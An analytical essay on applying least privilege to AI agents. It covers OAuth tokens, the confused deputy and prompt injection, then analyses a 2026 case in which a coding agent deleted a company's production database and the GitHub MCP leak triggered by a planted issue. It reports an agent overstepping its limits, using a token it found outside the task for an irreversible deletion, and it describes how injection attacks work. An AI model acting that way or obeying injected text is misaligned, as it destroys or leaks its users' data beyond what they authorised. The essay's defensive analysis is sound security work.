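# Least privilege for AI agents: why it is hard to apply and who should bear the burden

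## What least privilege means and how agents come to hold access

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program or person should have only the access the job requires. A payroll program, for example, should be able to read salary records but not the legal department's files. The rule is about fifty years old and hardly anyone in the field disputes it, but few organisations follow it. Following it has become harder since companies began giving access to AI agents. In these systems, a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human direction at each step. The same agent may book a meeting and edit the company website five minutes later, and those tasks require different access.

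### The principles of 1975

The usual source for the rule is *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial in which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles. Teachers still give students the original page, as Levchenko (2017) did in *Principles* for a computer security course. The tutorial says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason it gives is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, rather than from attackers. Limiting privileges also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone investigates a misused privilege.

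Fail-safe defaults is a companion principle to least privilege that also matters for agents. Under this principle, a system denies access by default and permits it only under specified conditions. The argument for this is that users will complain if a designer forgets to permit something legitimate, but if the designer forgets to forbid something dangerous, everything keeps working and the gap may stay open for years.

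The other companion principle is psychological acceptability, which means that people must find a protection easy to use and understand, or they will use it wrongly. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, add that people tend to reject or disable burdensome mechanisms. This principle is in tension with the other two, because a system that starts from no access and permits very little will refuse often, and each refusal takes up somebody's time.

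### Permission, scope, token and authority

Suppose a woman asks an assistant program to find a free hour on Thursday in her work calendar. The program needs one *permission*, to read that calendar. A permission allows one kind of operation on one resource.

Services usually offer permissions in bundles called *scopes*. One of Google's calendar scopes lets a program view events on all of a user's calendars. A program that receives this scope for the Thursday request can also read her family calendar. The widest scope lets a program see, edit, share and permanently delete every calendar she can access.

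Sometimes a program has to accept a wide bundle of permissions to get the one it needs. Cronofy, whose software connects to people's calendars, tells customers that it needs full access to create calendars, and that the same scope includes deleting them. It adds that none of its code can delete a calendar. This is the company's own account, but it shows that an ordinary program's code often limits it more than its permissions do. An agent with a short, fixed list of tools keeps some of this protection, but one that can run commands and write its own requests can produce the missing code as it works.

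The program shows what it is allowed to do by presenting a *token*, a string of characters that a service accepts as proof that its bearer may act within certain scopes. The common standard for issuing tokens is OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on another site. If she gives the printing service her password, it can access everything in her account, and she can only end that access by changing the password, which also shuts out every other program that uses it. Under OAuth, she approves the request on a server that the photo site trusts, and the printing service receives a token with a set scope and lifetime.

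*Authority* is broader than any of these. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines it as the set of operations on resources that an agent can bring about at a given moment, either directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. This includes everything a token allows, even if the token was made for a narrower purpose. In April 2026, for example, an agent deleted a company's database with a token made for domain names. Permissions also combine. An agent that can both read a calendar and send email can send the calendar to a stranger, although each permission is fairly harmless alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026), a paper on such combinations, adds a case that a review of permissions easily misses, in which an agent cannot open some sensitive data but can approve another party's request to open it.

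### Borrowed access and an identity of one's own

Agents get access in two ways, both of which OAuth supports. A user can delegate her own access so that the agent acts on her behalf, or the organisation deploying the agent can give it its own identity and permissions, much as it would open an account for a new employee.

An agent that borrows a user's access is quick to set up, but it may be able to reach everything the user can, which for a system administrator is a great deal. Parkinson and colleagues note that excess authority persists among people because they never use most of it. An agent trying every route to finish a task can't be counted on to leave it unused.

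An agent with its own identity can be given less access than any of the people it serves, and according to Parkinson and colleagues, industry guidance recommends a separate identity for each agent. But when one identity serves a whole department, it needs enough access for everyone's work, and a junior employee may obtain information through the agent that she could not open herself. In both arrangements, somebody sets the agent's access when issuing it, and the part of the agent that plans its actions cannot see how much access it has.

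### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority for the wrong party. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into something a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory. Staff had therefore given it permission to write any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. The compiler let each user name a file to receive debugging output, and one user typed the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

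Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's access, and could not state which it was using for a given file. Patching the rules did not help much. When he last wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they took fourteen logical "ands" and "ors". His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler a capability for the destination, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it.

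Under least privilege, a licence for the statistics file alone would have saved the bills. But Hardy notes that the statistics file needs protection too, since a user could just as well have typed that name. Least privilege is worth having because it limits the loss, but a deputy with only the access its job requires can still misuse that access at someone else's bidding.

The confusion is worse with language models. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as if its user had written it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. The model receives the recruiter's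 request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what should come next, with no internal marker separating orders from data. Database engineers had a similar problem with SQL injection, where text typed into a web form could run as a command, and solved it by making the database keep commands and data apart. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will solve prompt injection so completely.

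An agent sometimes needs to follow instructions that the user did not type, although this can look like the weakness that injection exploits. It has to take direction from the documentation of its tools to learn how to use them, so a filter cannot simply discard every instruction that came from elsewhere. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates harmful injection from helpful adjustment by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

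David C advises developers to assume that the trick will sometimes work, and to measure the potential harm by what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He wants ordinary software, rather than the model's judgement, to constrain what the system can do. He also passes on a simple rule that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have no more power than a stranger. The rule is attractive, but an assistant that reads mail to answer it and update a calendar needs more access than that, and somebody still has to decide how much.

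### Over-privilege and shortfall

Least privilege means that an agent holds exactly the permissions its task needs for as long as the task lasts. Any permissions it holds beyond those are *over-privilege*, and any needed permissions it lacks are a *shortfall*.

Over-privilege in this sense depends on the task as well as the access granted. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of skills, the packages of instructions and code that people add to agents, notes that the same action can be legitimate under one request and excessive under another. Fixed permissions can also give an agent too much access and too little at the same time, as *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a paper on training agents to use less access, points out. Suppose the woman with the calendar asks her assistant to move a work meeting, and it holds only the scope for viewing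 events on all her calendars. It can read her family calendar, which the task doesn't require, but it can't move the meeting.

Most grants are fixed: somebody sets G once and the agent then works through many tasks. If the agent must never stop for lack of access, G has to contain the union of all the tasks' needs,

G ⊇ N(*t*₁) ∪ N(*t*₂) ∪ … ∪ N(*t*ₙ).

Imagine an office agent with five regular tasks. Each needs four permissions, one of which, reading the staff directory, is common to all.

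| Task | Permissions besides reading the staff directory |
|---|---|
| Arrange a meeting | read the calendar; add an event; send an invitation |
| Answer a customer | read the support mailbox; read the order; send a reply |
| Issue an invoice | read the price list; create an invoice; post it to the accounts |
| Correct the website | read a draft page; edit it; publish the site |
| Drop a supplier | read the supplier list; delete the record; close the supplier's login |

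The union contains 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 permissions. Each task uses 4 of them and leaves 12, or 75% of the grant, unneeded. While the agent arranges a meeting, it can also delete supplier records and publish the website, and an attacker could try to make it do so by putting a malicious line in a meeting request.

More generally, if *n* tasks need *k* permissions each, with *c* common to all and no other overlap, the grant holds *c* + *n*(*k* − *c*) permissions, and each task runs with (*n* − 1)(*k* − *c*) more than it needs. For ten tasks that need four permissions each and share one, the excess is 27 out of 31, or 87%. The excess is smaller when tasks are more alike. Five tasks that share three of their four permissions need a grant of 8, and half of it is excess. The excess in a fixed grant therefore grows with the variety of the work, and people buy general-purpose agents to do varied work.

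The percentages weight every permission equally, although closing a login is plainly worse than reading a price list. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, but they give reading private data the same weight as reading public data and deal with confidentiality separately.

One could instead grant only the permissions that every task needs. In the example, this leaves no over-privilege, but each task is three permissions short, and someone must grant those while the agent waits. Usually the user does this by answering approval requests. Answering many of them wears down the user's attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

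### Why an agent's needs are hard to list in advance

For an ordinary program, the set N(*t*) is largely knowable before the program runs. A phone app generally has a single purpose, as Christodorescu and colleagues put it. Its developer can choose the permissions and show them to the user at installation, and an outsider can analyse the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed program to inspect, only a request in ordinary language that can change.

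Their example is a browser agent told to post the comment "we're done" on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to reach that page and write in the comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write, but it has now read a page where strangers may have left text. Whoever recalculates the agent's permissions can wipe its working memory first, which is safe but throws away useful context, or keep the memory and let untrusted text influence the decision. And if issue 745 turns out to depend on another issue, a good summary requires reading that one too, so N(*t*) grows for a reason that nobody could have found in the request.

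*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), which tests permissions set task by task, is more hopeful. It argues that companies settled for permissions by job role because no one could reissue a human employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can work out the permissions when the task is assigned. Reissuing access does seem more practical for agents, since issuing a fresh token takes far less work than reconfiguring an employee's account. The claim that software can work out the permissions from the text is less convincing, because the text gives only the user's goal, often vaguely, and N(*t*) also depends on how the agent reaches that goal.

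Even when N(*t*) can be known, people may not limit access to it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, automated routines for jobs such as testing code, had more access than they needed. They also cite one vendor's finding that identities across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. That second figure measures use, and a permission to restore a backup may go unused for years and still be necessary. The workflow figure is stronger evidence of excess access, because such routines are written down in advance and their owners had still not reduced the access to match. Agents worsen an existing problem, part of which was always who would do the work of limiting access.

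### Who could do the limiting

Four parties can take it. The *service platform* is the company whose system the agent acts on, such as Google with its calendars, and it defines the scopes. If its narrowest scope covers all of a person's calendars, nobody else can issue a token for just one; they can only put another check in front of the token. The *agent vendor* supplies the agent product, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, and chooses its tools, its default settings and when it stops to ask. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the agent to work on its own systems and data, and it creates the identities and hands out the tokens. The *user* gives the agent its task. She often has the least control over scopes, tools and tokens, but she may be the only one who knows what *t* is.

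Other writers divide the field differently. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces authority from the human user through the deployer, the main agent and any sub-agents to the tool. This suits an engineer who wants to follow a request, but it is less suited to assigning responsibility, because software cannot hold a duty and the vendor has no layer of its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closer to dividing the work between parties. It proposes that developers fit permissions to the current task, deployers decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and cloud platforms supply isolated environments for agents to run in. Here, a cloud platform is where the agent runs, which need not be the service it acts on.

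One person can also fill more than one of these roles. A freelance programmer who installs a coding agent on her own laptop is both deployer and user, and she has no security department to choose the token for her.

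## A token made for domain names deletes a database: PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS is a small American company that makes booking, payment and customer-record software for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent working on its systems deleted its production database, the live one those firms relied on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool from Anysphere, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database on Railway, a cloud platform that runs software and stores data for other companies. Railway was the service platform, Anysphere the agent vendor and PocketOS the deployer.

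Nearly all public information about the deletion comes from PocketOS and Railway, which both have an interest in how it is seen. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion the next day in a long post on X that the press quoted heavily, and Railway published an account on 28 April. The two accounts agree on the order of events but not on what happened to the backups.

### The deletion and the recovery

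The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into what Crane calls a credential mismatch. Neither side has explained the term, but presumably a login or key did not work where the agent tried to use it. If so, the agent lacked the access it needed, and the safe response was to stop and ask.

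Instead it set out to delete a Railway *volume*, a unit of storage that holds a database's files. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give the platform commands. The request contained the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the identifier of a volume, which turned out to hold production data. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

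The backups disappeared along with the data, and the latest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these firms, his customers, reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026).

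Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). But Crane had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

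Crane believed that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the database and that the deletion had destroyed both. Abdelwahab, Railway's developer relations engineer, disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems, and that Railway keeps a further set off site in case of disaster, whether or not a customer has configured backups. The successful recovery supports his account. But PocketOS could not reach those copies itself, so they were no help until somebody at Railway stepped in.

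After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied with a list of the safety rules it had broken, which headlines called a confession. But the reply is not evidence of the agent's reasons, because a language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible continuation of the conversation. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, points out that the model could list the rules simply because they were in the text it was working from. One rule quoted in the reply forbade destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code. Read literally, that rule did not cover a request to Railway. Abdelwahab's explanation, that the agent took deletion to be a reasonable step towards fixing something else, is also a guess. The recorded commands are enough to show what access the agent had.

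### What the token was for and what it could do

Crane had made the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses people use to reach a company's services. He says he got no warning when he created it that it carried "blanket authority" over Railway's API, as Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reports. He says he would never have stored it if he had known.

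The agent used an account token, which allows any action its owner may perform, anywhere in the account. Railway's software could check that the token was genuine and that the account had access to the volume, and both were true. The request would have looked wrong to someone who knew that the token was meant for domains, but Railway's system had no record of that purpose. Only the people at PocketOS knew it.

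Crane also complained that Railway's tokens had blanket permissions across environments, and called for tokens that customers could scope. He was partly mistaken, because Railway's *Public API* documentation lists three types of token customers can create in the dashboard, and the narrowest works in only one environment of one project. The last column of the table below applies each type's limits to the events of 24 April.

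| Token | Where it works | What it can do there | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Everywhere its owner has access | Anything its owner may do | Yes |
| Workspace | One workspace, such as a team's | Use all the workspace's resources | Yes, if production was in that workspace |
| Project, for production | One environment | Any operation | Yes |
| Project, for staging | One environment | Any operation | No |

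The distinction between broad and narrow tokens was not new either. By August 2025, Railway's *Public API Reference* stated that an account-wide token could reach all of its owner's resources and told customers not to share it.

Crane was right, however, that customers could not choose which operations a token allowed. The writer at The Daily WTF, who is otherwise hard on him, went through the steps of creating a project token and was never able to choose what it could do. The token's scope depended on where in the dashboard the customer began creating it. The writer concluded that a token made to change domain settings in production could also delete production volumes.

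A narrower token would not have ruled out the deletion, which limits how much blame the choice of token deserves. If Crane had read the documentation closely and picked the narrowest token that could manage his production domains, his other projects would have been safe. But the narrowest token with the two permissions the job needed, to add a domain and to remove one, also allowed `volumeDelete`, and only Railway could have offered a narrower one. The agent could have found that token in the same file and sent the same request.

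Customers had run into this before. In the Railway forum thread *API Token Read Only Access*, mariocodesforfun asked whether there was a token that could read but not change or delete. The answer was that tokens should inherit their creator's access, so one could invite a second user with a limited role and use that user's token. This may work, but it requires adding a fictitious user to restrict a program. Another customer later asked in the same thread for read-only tokens to give "a little more peace of mind" when using agents.

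Railway also knew that choosing a token was error-prone. When Railway (2026) announced a new way for outside programs to connect in January, it described customers creating a token with the right scope, pasting it into another product and hoping they hadn't got the permissions wrong. Abdelwahab concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access. In the current documentation, for example, the customer gets the broadest token by selecting "No workspace", which a hurried person could easily mistake for the narrowest option.

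### Why Railway carried out the command

According to Abdelwahab, once a program proves its identity and sends a command, the API runs it. This suits the programs for which Railway built the API. A company's deployment script may run at three in the morning, put up a temporary copy of the website, test it and remove it. If the platform required confirmation before removing the copy, nobody would be there to give it, and the temporary copies would pile up. The programmer who wrote the script already decided whether it should delete anything, and colleagues may have reviewed the script and run it many times since.

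An agent sends the same kind of request as a script, but it composes its sequence of commands as it works, so nobody has reviewed the sequence beforehand. Railway's servers could not distinguish the two from the request alone. The token was valid, so they responded as they would have to a script.

When someone deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data, and the customer could cancel in the meantime. Through the API, `volumeDelete` took effect at once, and the customer could not undo it. Cooper called the command a "legacy endpoint" that lacked the delay. It may well have been old code, but Railway's documentation presents the public API as the same one that powers the dashboard and recommends it for automated work, where a person is least likely to be watching.

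Crane wanted every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as typing the volume's name or approving a message sent by text or email. Typing the name would not meet that requirement, because an agent that can look up a volume's identifier can presumably look up its name. A text message to a person would have worked here, but requiring one would also stop every script that deletes things legitimately.

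The Daily WTF doubts that APIs should ask for confirmation at all. The article argues that most cloud providers don't, because they already treat holding the right credentials as a sign of intent, and that the proper protection is a key with narrow permissions, stored safely. In a comment at The Daily WTF, a reader describes a compromise on Amazon's cloud service, where a customer can mark a resource as protected and let only privileged staff remove the mark, so that an ordinary token can't delete the resource. The reader adds that an agent whose credentials allow it to remove the protection just needs two calls instead of one. The protection therefore depends on separating permissions by operation. With a token like Crane's, which covered everything he could do, the agent could also have removed the protection.

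### The case against each party

PocketOS can be faulted for leaving a powerful token where an agent could find it and for relying on one supplier for both its database and its recent backups. When critics on social media said the company had given the agent too much access, Crane answered that he "didn't give it access, it found it", as Information Age reports. This defence is weak because Parkinson and colleagues' definition of authority counts any credential an agent can reach, and a person who runs an agent on a computer full of keys has, in practice, given the agent access to them.

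Crane conceded more in a reply quoted by PC Gamer's *Here we go again*: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." He then asked whether a driver who has paid for airbags is to blame for the crash when the airbags turn out not to exist. The comparison fits the missing delay on deletion fairly well, since a customer who had seen the 48-hour window in the dashboard had reason to expect it elsewhere. It fits the token less well, because Railway had published what an account token could access. The Daily WTF accuses PocketOS of putting the key in source control, the shared store of a company's code. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab supports that charge, and both say the key was on a local computer.

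Cursor's part is the hardest to judge because facts about its settings are missing. Crane says that he had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration and that Cursor's published advice emphasises human approval for privileged operations. The agent still deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete. Such rules are instructions to the model and do not remove any permissions. The year before, an agent from the software company Replit had deleted data on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes, according to its user's posts, reported by Fortune (2025).

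The Daily WTF defends Cursor by saying that it requires approval for every action through an outside company's tools unless the customer lists those tools as exceptions, and that teams like PocketOS turn such protections off. Many teams may do so, but the agent sent this request with curl, an ordinary command-line program, rather than a tool supplied by Railway, so the rule about outside tools does not settle who was at fault. No published account establishes whether anyone at PocketOS had turned off approval for commands or whether Cursor failed to ask when it should have. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

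The case against Railway is that the deletion was instant, its tokens were not limited by operation, and the data took two days to recover. In his first public reply to Crane, Cooper said the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". He later told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had a fully permitted token, and that the improvements under discussion were already in development. Abdelwahab was more candid, admitting both that the token process was confusing and that there was a gap between the dashboard and the API. Cooper has a point that PocketOS supplied the token, but Railway decided what permissions a token could have.

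### Making deletion reversible

Railway made its main repair within a week. *Changelog #0288*, dated 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through Railway's API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays deleting the backups too. If this had been in place on 24 April, Crane, who noticed the deletion almost immediately, could have cancelled it that afternoon without waiting for Railway.

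After the change, an agent with an account token can still order the deletion of a production volume, but the deletion takes two days to become final. This delay is a sensible complement to least privilege because it works even when the customer has chosen the wrong token or the agent misuses a permission it needs. It also barely affects deployment scripts, which can continue without waiting for the erasure.

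But a delay helps only if the action can be undone and someone notices in time. A volume deleted at the start of a long holiday weekend could be permanently gone before the staff return. And if an agent had used the same token to copy the rental firms' customer records to a stranger, a grace period would not have helped recover them. Preventing that requires a token that cannot read the records.

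Railway also offers agents a route with less access, a remote MCP server that gives them a fixed set of tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects to share. The agent then receives a short-lived token, and no token needs to be stored in a file. Railway's list of updates dates the remote server to 17 April, a week before the deletion, though press summaries of Railway's response can give the impression that all its agent protections were new. Abdelwahab's claim that the predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. Even if PocketOS had connected Cursor through the remote server on the day it launched, the old account token would still have been in its file.

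The closest Railway has since come to letting customers limit a token by operation is in the access that users grant through the browser. Its guide to authentication for agents, as of the end of August 2026, lists three levels of this access for a workspace or project: viewer, member and admin. Access tokens last an hour. An agent that only needs to inspect a project can therefore get less power than one that has to change it, which Crane's options didn't allow. The guide also mentions "a few capability scopes", but describes none that would let an agent change domains without also letting it delete volumes. For the ordinary tokens that scripts use, Railway lists the same three types as before and advises choosing the narrowest.

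Other controls restrict people, and so restrict their agents only indirectly. Railway's *Guardrails* describes three policies that an administrator can impose on a whole workspace, and that apply to the API as well as the dashboard. They cover creating public domains, opening certain network connections and deploying code from unapproved sources, but not deletion. Only customers on certain plans with committed spending can use them. Railway's *Environment RBAC* describes how enterprise customers can close production to everyone except administrators. This could protect a large company from a junior developer's agent, but it probably would not have blocked a token made by a founder, who is likely to be an administrator.

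Meanwhile, Railway has made the full API easier to use. Abdelwahab wrote in April that agents should work through interfaces designed for them, not through the raw API with a token from a configuration file. By July, the company's command-line program, which its guide recommends for coding agents on a user's machine, included a command that Railway says can search the whole API and run authenticated operations directly. The command is useful to agents, but it also lets them find `volumeDelete`. In August, Railway (2026) extended the undo again, letting customers restore storage buckets awaiting deletion. It still offered no standing token limited to domain names.

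## Choosing a GitHub token for an agent whose tasks change

Since 2022, GitHub, the site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it, has offered roughly the narrow kind of token that Railway lacked. GitHub keeps each project's code in a *repository*, and a customer can limit a token to one repository and one kind of operation there, such as reading its *issues* (the bug reports and requests that people post). The freelance programmer who runs a coding agent on her own laptop can therefore give it almost exactly the access one task needs, but she has to work out what that access is for each new task.

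### Two kinds of personal access token

A personal access token lets a program use GitHub on behalf of the person who made it. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two kinds, classic and fine-grained, and recommends fine-grained tokens wherever they work. When GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens, it noted that classic tokens can reach everything their owner can reach and may never expire. People can still create classic tokens.

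| Choice | Classic token | Fine-grained token |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Any | Any |
| Expiry | A preset period or a date | A period or none, unless an organisation sets a maximum |
| Whose repositories | No choice | One user's or one organisation's |
| Which repositories | No choice; all that she can access | All of that owner's, or a selection |
| Which operations | Broad scopes, such as `repo` | Individual permissions, most with a choice of reading or writing |
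| Approval | None, though an organisation can block classic tokens | An administrator's, if the organisation requires it |

The list of scopes is the only choice that limits what a program can do with a classic token. To work with repositories from the command line, a user has to select `repo`, which covers both public and private repositories.

The fine-grained form takes longer. A count of GitHub's published list gives 49 permissions for a programmer to consider when making a token for her own account, and more than 50 when making one for an organisation. To choose correctly, she has to know which requests the agent will send and look up the permissions for each, because some requests need several permissions and others accept any one of several.

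GitHub makes this easier with links that pre-fill the form for common jobs. An agent vendor could publish such a link for its own product. But GitHub's template for updating code and opening a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can review, also lets the program edit the project's automated workflows. In the template's description, GitHub tells people to remove that permission if they don't need it. Even a ready-made narrow token is therefore somewhat too broad for many of its users.

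### How the Model Context Protocol uses the token

Many agents reach GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that Railway's remote server also uses. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends it a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it requires. If the model chooses the tool for listing issues and names a repository, the server sends GitHub the matching request with the user's token. GitHub's response is then added to the text the model reads. An agent that supports MCP can use a new server without custom code. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that counts MCP servers in the tens of thousands.

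GitHub publishes its own MCP server, an open-source program separate from the site. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, explains that the server can reach private data because it works on the user's account. If an agent works only through this server, the server's tools and token therefore limit what it can do. Offering fewer tools does little if the agent can also run commands and find the token, as the agent at PocketOS did.

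### Three tasks and a token that fits the first

Parkinson and colleagues use GitHub's server as their main example. A classic token with the `repo` scope gives an agent access to about 40 of the server's tools, 16 of which can make changes. The agent can use them in any repository its user can reach. If the user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools in that repository.

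Suppose the freelance programmer can access 30 repositories. The token then allows

40 tools × 30 repositories = 1,200 pairs,

of which 16 × 30 = 480 can change something. The task needs two. The sum is rough, since some tools may not act on a particular repository, but a more careful count would hardly rescue the classic token.

A fine-grained token fits this task well. She limits it to the one repository and to reading issues, so the agent can't open her private code or publish anything.

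Her next request is to fix a failing build, the automated process that turns code into a working program and tests it. The agent has to change code, which the token doesn't allow. She could have added permission to write code from the start, but the agent may also need to read the build's logs, open a pull request or edit the workflow that runs the build. Which of these it needs may not be clear until it has found the fault. Fine-grained tokens also don't work with GitHub's Checks API, an interface for test results, so she can't give the agent access to it by changing the token's permissions.

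After that she moves to another repository, and what she has to do depends on who owns it.

| The next repository | What she needs |
|---|---|
| Another of her own | The same kind of token, with this repository selected |
| One in an organisation she belongs to | A second token, and perhaps an administrator's approval |
| A client's, where she is an outside collaborator | A classic token |
| A public project she doesn't belong to, if the agent must change it | A classic token |

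A freelancer may well be an outside collaborator on her clients' repositories. In that case the narrow token cannot do the job at all, and the classic token, which can, again gives the agent access to all 30 repositories. GitHub acknowledges these gaps and says it is working to close them. Until it does, GitHub is responsible for part of the excess access, because the user has no narrower option.

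She might instead make a token for each task. GitHub allows 50 fine-grained tokens per person, which is enough for a while. But if she keeps them all in files the agent can read, the agent has their combined permissions, which recreates the wide grant. Something outside the agent has to hold the tokens and give it one at a time.

An organisation can do this with a GitHub App, a program registered with GitHub under its own identity. Parkinson and colleagues note that an app can issue tokens that last an hour and work only in named repositories with named permissions. GitHub recommends apps over personal tokens for organisations and for long-running connections. An app is a good way to issue tokens if the organisation has someone to run it, but a person or another program must still decide which repositories and permissions to name.

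### Excess access before agents

People gave programs too much access well before they had AI agents. *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows*, a 2022 USENIX Security paper by Koishybayev and six colleagues, found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that identities used only 1% of their permissions. Microsoft had a commercial interest in that finding. Joy Chik, a Microsoft executive, reported it in a March 2023 post announcing new features of Entra, the company's product for managing identities and access.

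Neither figure covers the personal tokens that people make for agents, so neither shows how many users would choose `repo` over a fine-grained token.

Agents make excess permissions easier to exploit. A workflow that tests code runs the steps its author wrote, so an unneeded write permission goes unused unless an attacker takes over one of those steps. *GitInject* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents in workflows, points out that these agents inherit the workflow's token. They also have to read issues and pull requests from strangers to do their work, so an attacker may be able to use the unneeded permission by writing a persuasive issue.

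### How a public issue exposed private repositories

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated this on an account they had set up with one public repository, which contained a Pac-Man game, and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can post an issue in a public repository, and the researchers posted one with instructions meant for an agent.

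They then acted as the account's owner. Using Anthropic's Claude Desktop, connected to GitHub's MCP server, they asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, went to the private repositories, and put what it found into a pull request on the public one. Any visitor could then read the names of private projects, as well as the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

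By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the agent. Invariant Labs replies that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but gives no figure.

Nobody had tampered with the tools, and the token was valid for every step. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner therefore say that the fault is not in the server's code and that GitHub alone cannot fix it with a patch. They are right about the code, but as Parkinson and colleagues observe, a fine-grained token restricted to reading the one repository would have prevented the attack.

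Invariant Labs also recommends limiting agents to the repositories they need, but says ordinary token permissions are often too rigid for them. It proposes instead that an agent work in only one repository per session, a rule its own product enforces. The company therefore has an interest in finding tokens inadequate, although the freelance programmer's case suggests it is right. The rule would have stopped this leak, since the agent started in the public repository and could not have opened a private one. It would also block a legitimate bug fix that needs changes in two repositories.

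### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A programmer might reasonably want an agent to do each of the things it did in the demonstration, which were reading bug reports, consulting her private code and opening pull requests. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a note on the demonstration, the programmer Simon Willison calls the combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. The leak fails if any one of the three is missing.

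| What the agent can do | What a planted instruction can leak |
|---|---|
| Read strangers' text and private code, but not publish | Nothing, because the agent has no way to send it out |
| Read strangers' text and publish, but not read private code | Nothing private, because the agent has seen nothing private |
| Read private code and publish, but not read strangers' text | Nothing, because the instruction never reaches the agent |
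| All three | Private code |

Someone who reviews a token one permission at a time can easily miss this. GitHub's fine-grained form lists reading code and writing pull requests on separate lines, and a sensible person might approve both. Every fine-grained token can also read all public repositories, whatever boxes its owner ticks, so an agent with one can always reach text written by strangers.

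In October 2025, Meta turned the idea into a design rule called the Agents Rule of Two. As Parkinson and colleagues apply it, an agent must not combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and an external or state-changing channel in one session. The third item is broader than Willison's because it includes changing state as well as sending information out.

Under the rule, the programmer's three tasks can be riskier together than any one of them is alone. Suppose the first repository is public. Summarising its issues exposes the agent to untrusted input, and fixing its build lets the agent write where strangers can read. If the third task is in a private repository, the agent also has access to sensitive data. Each request is ordinary and each token suits its task, but a session that includes all three tasks breaks the rule.

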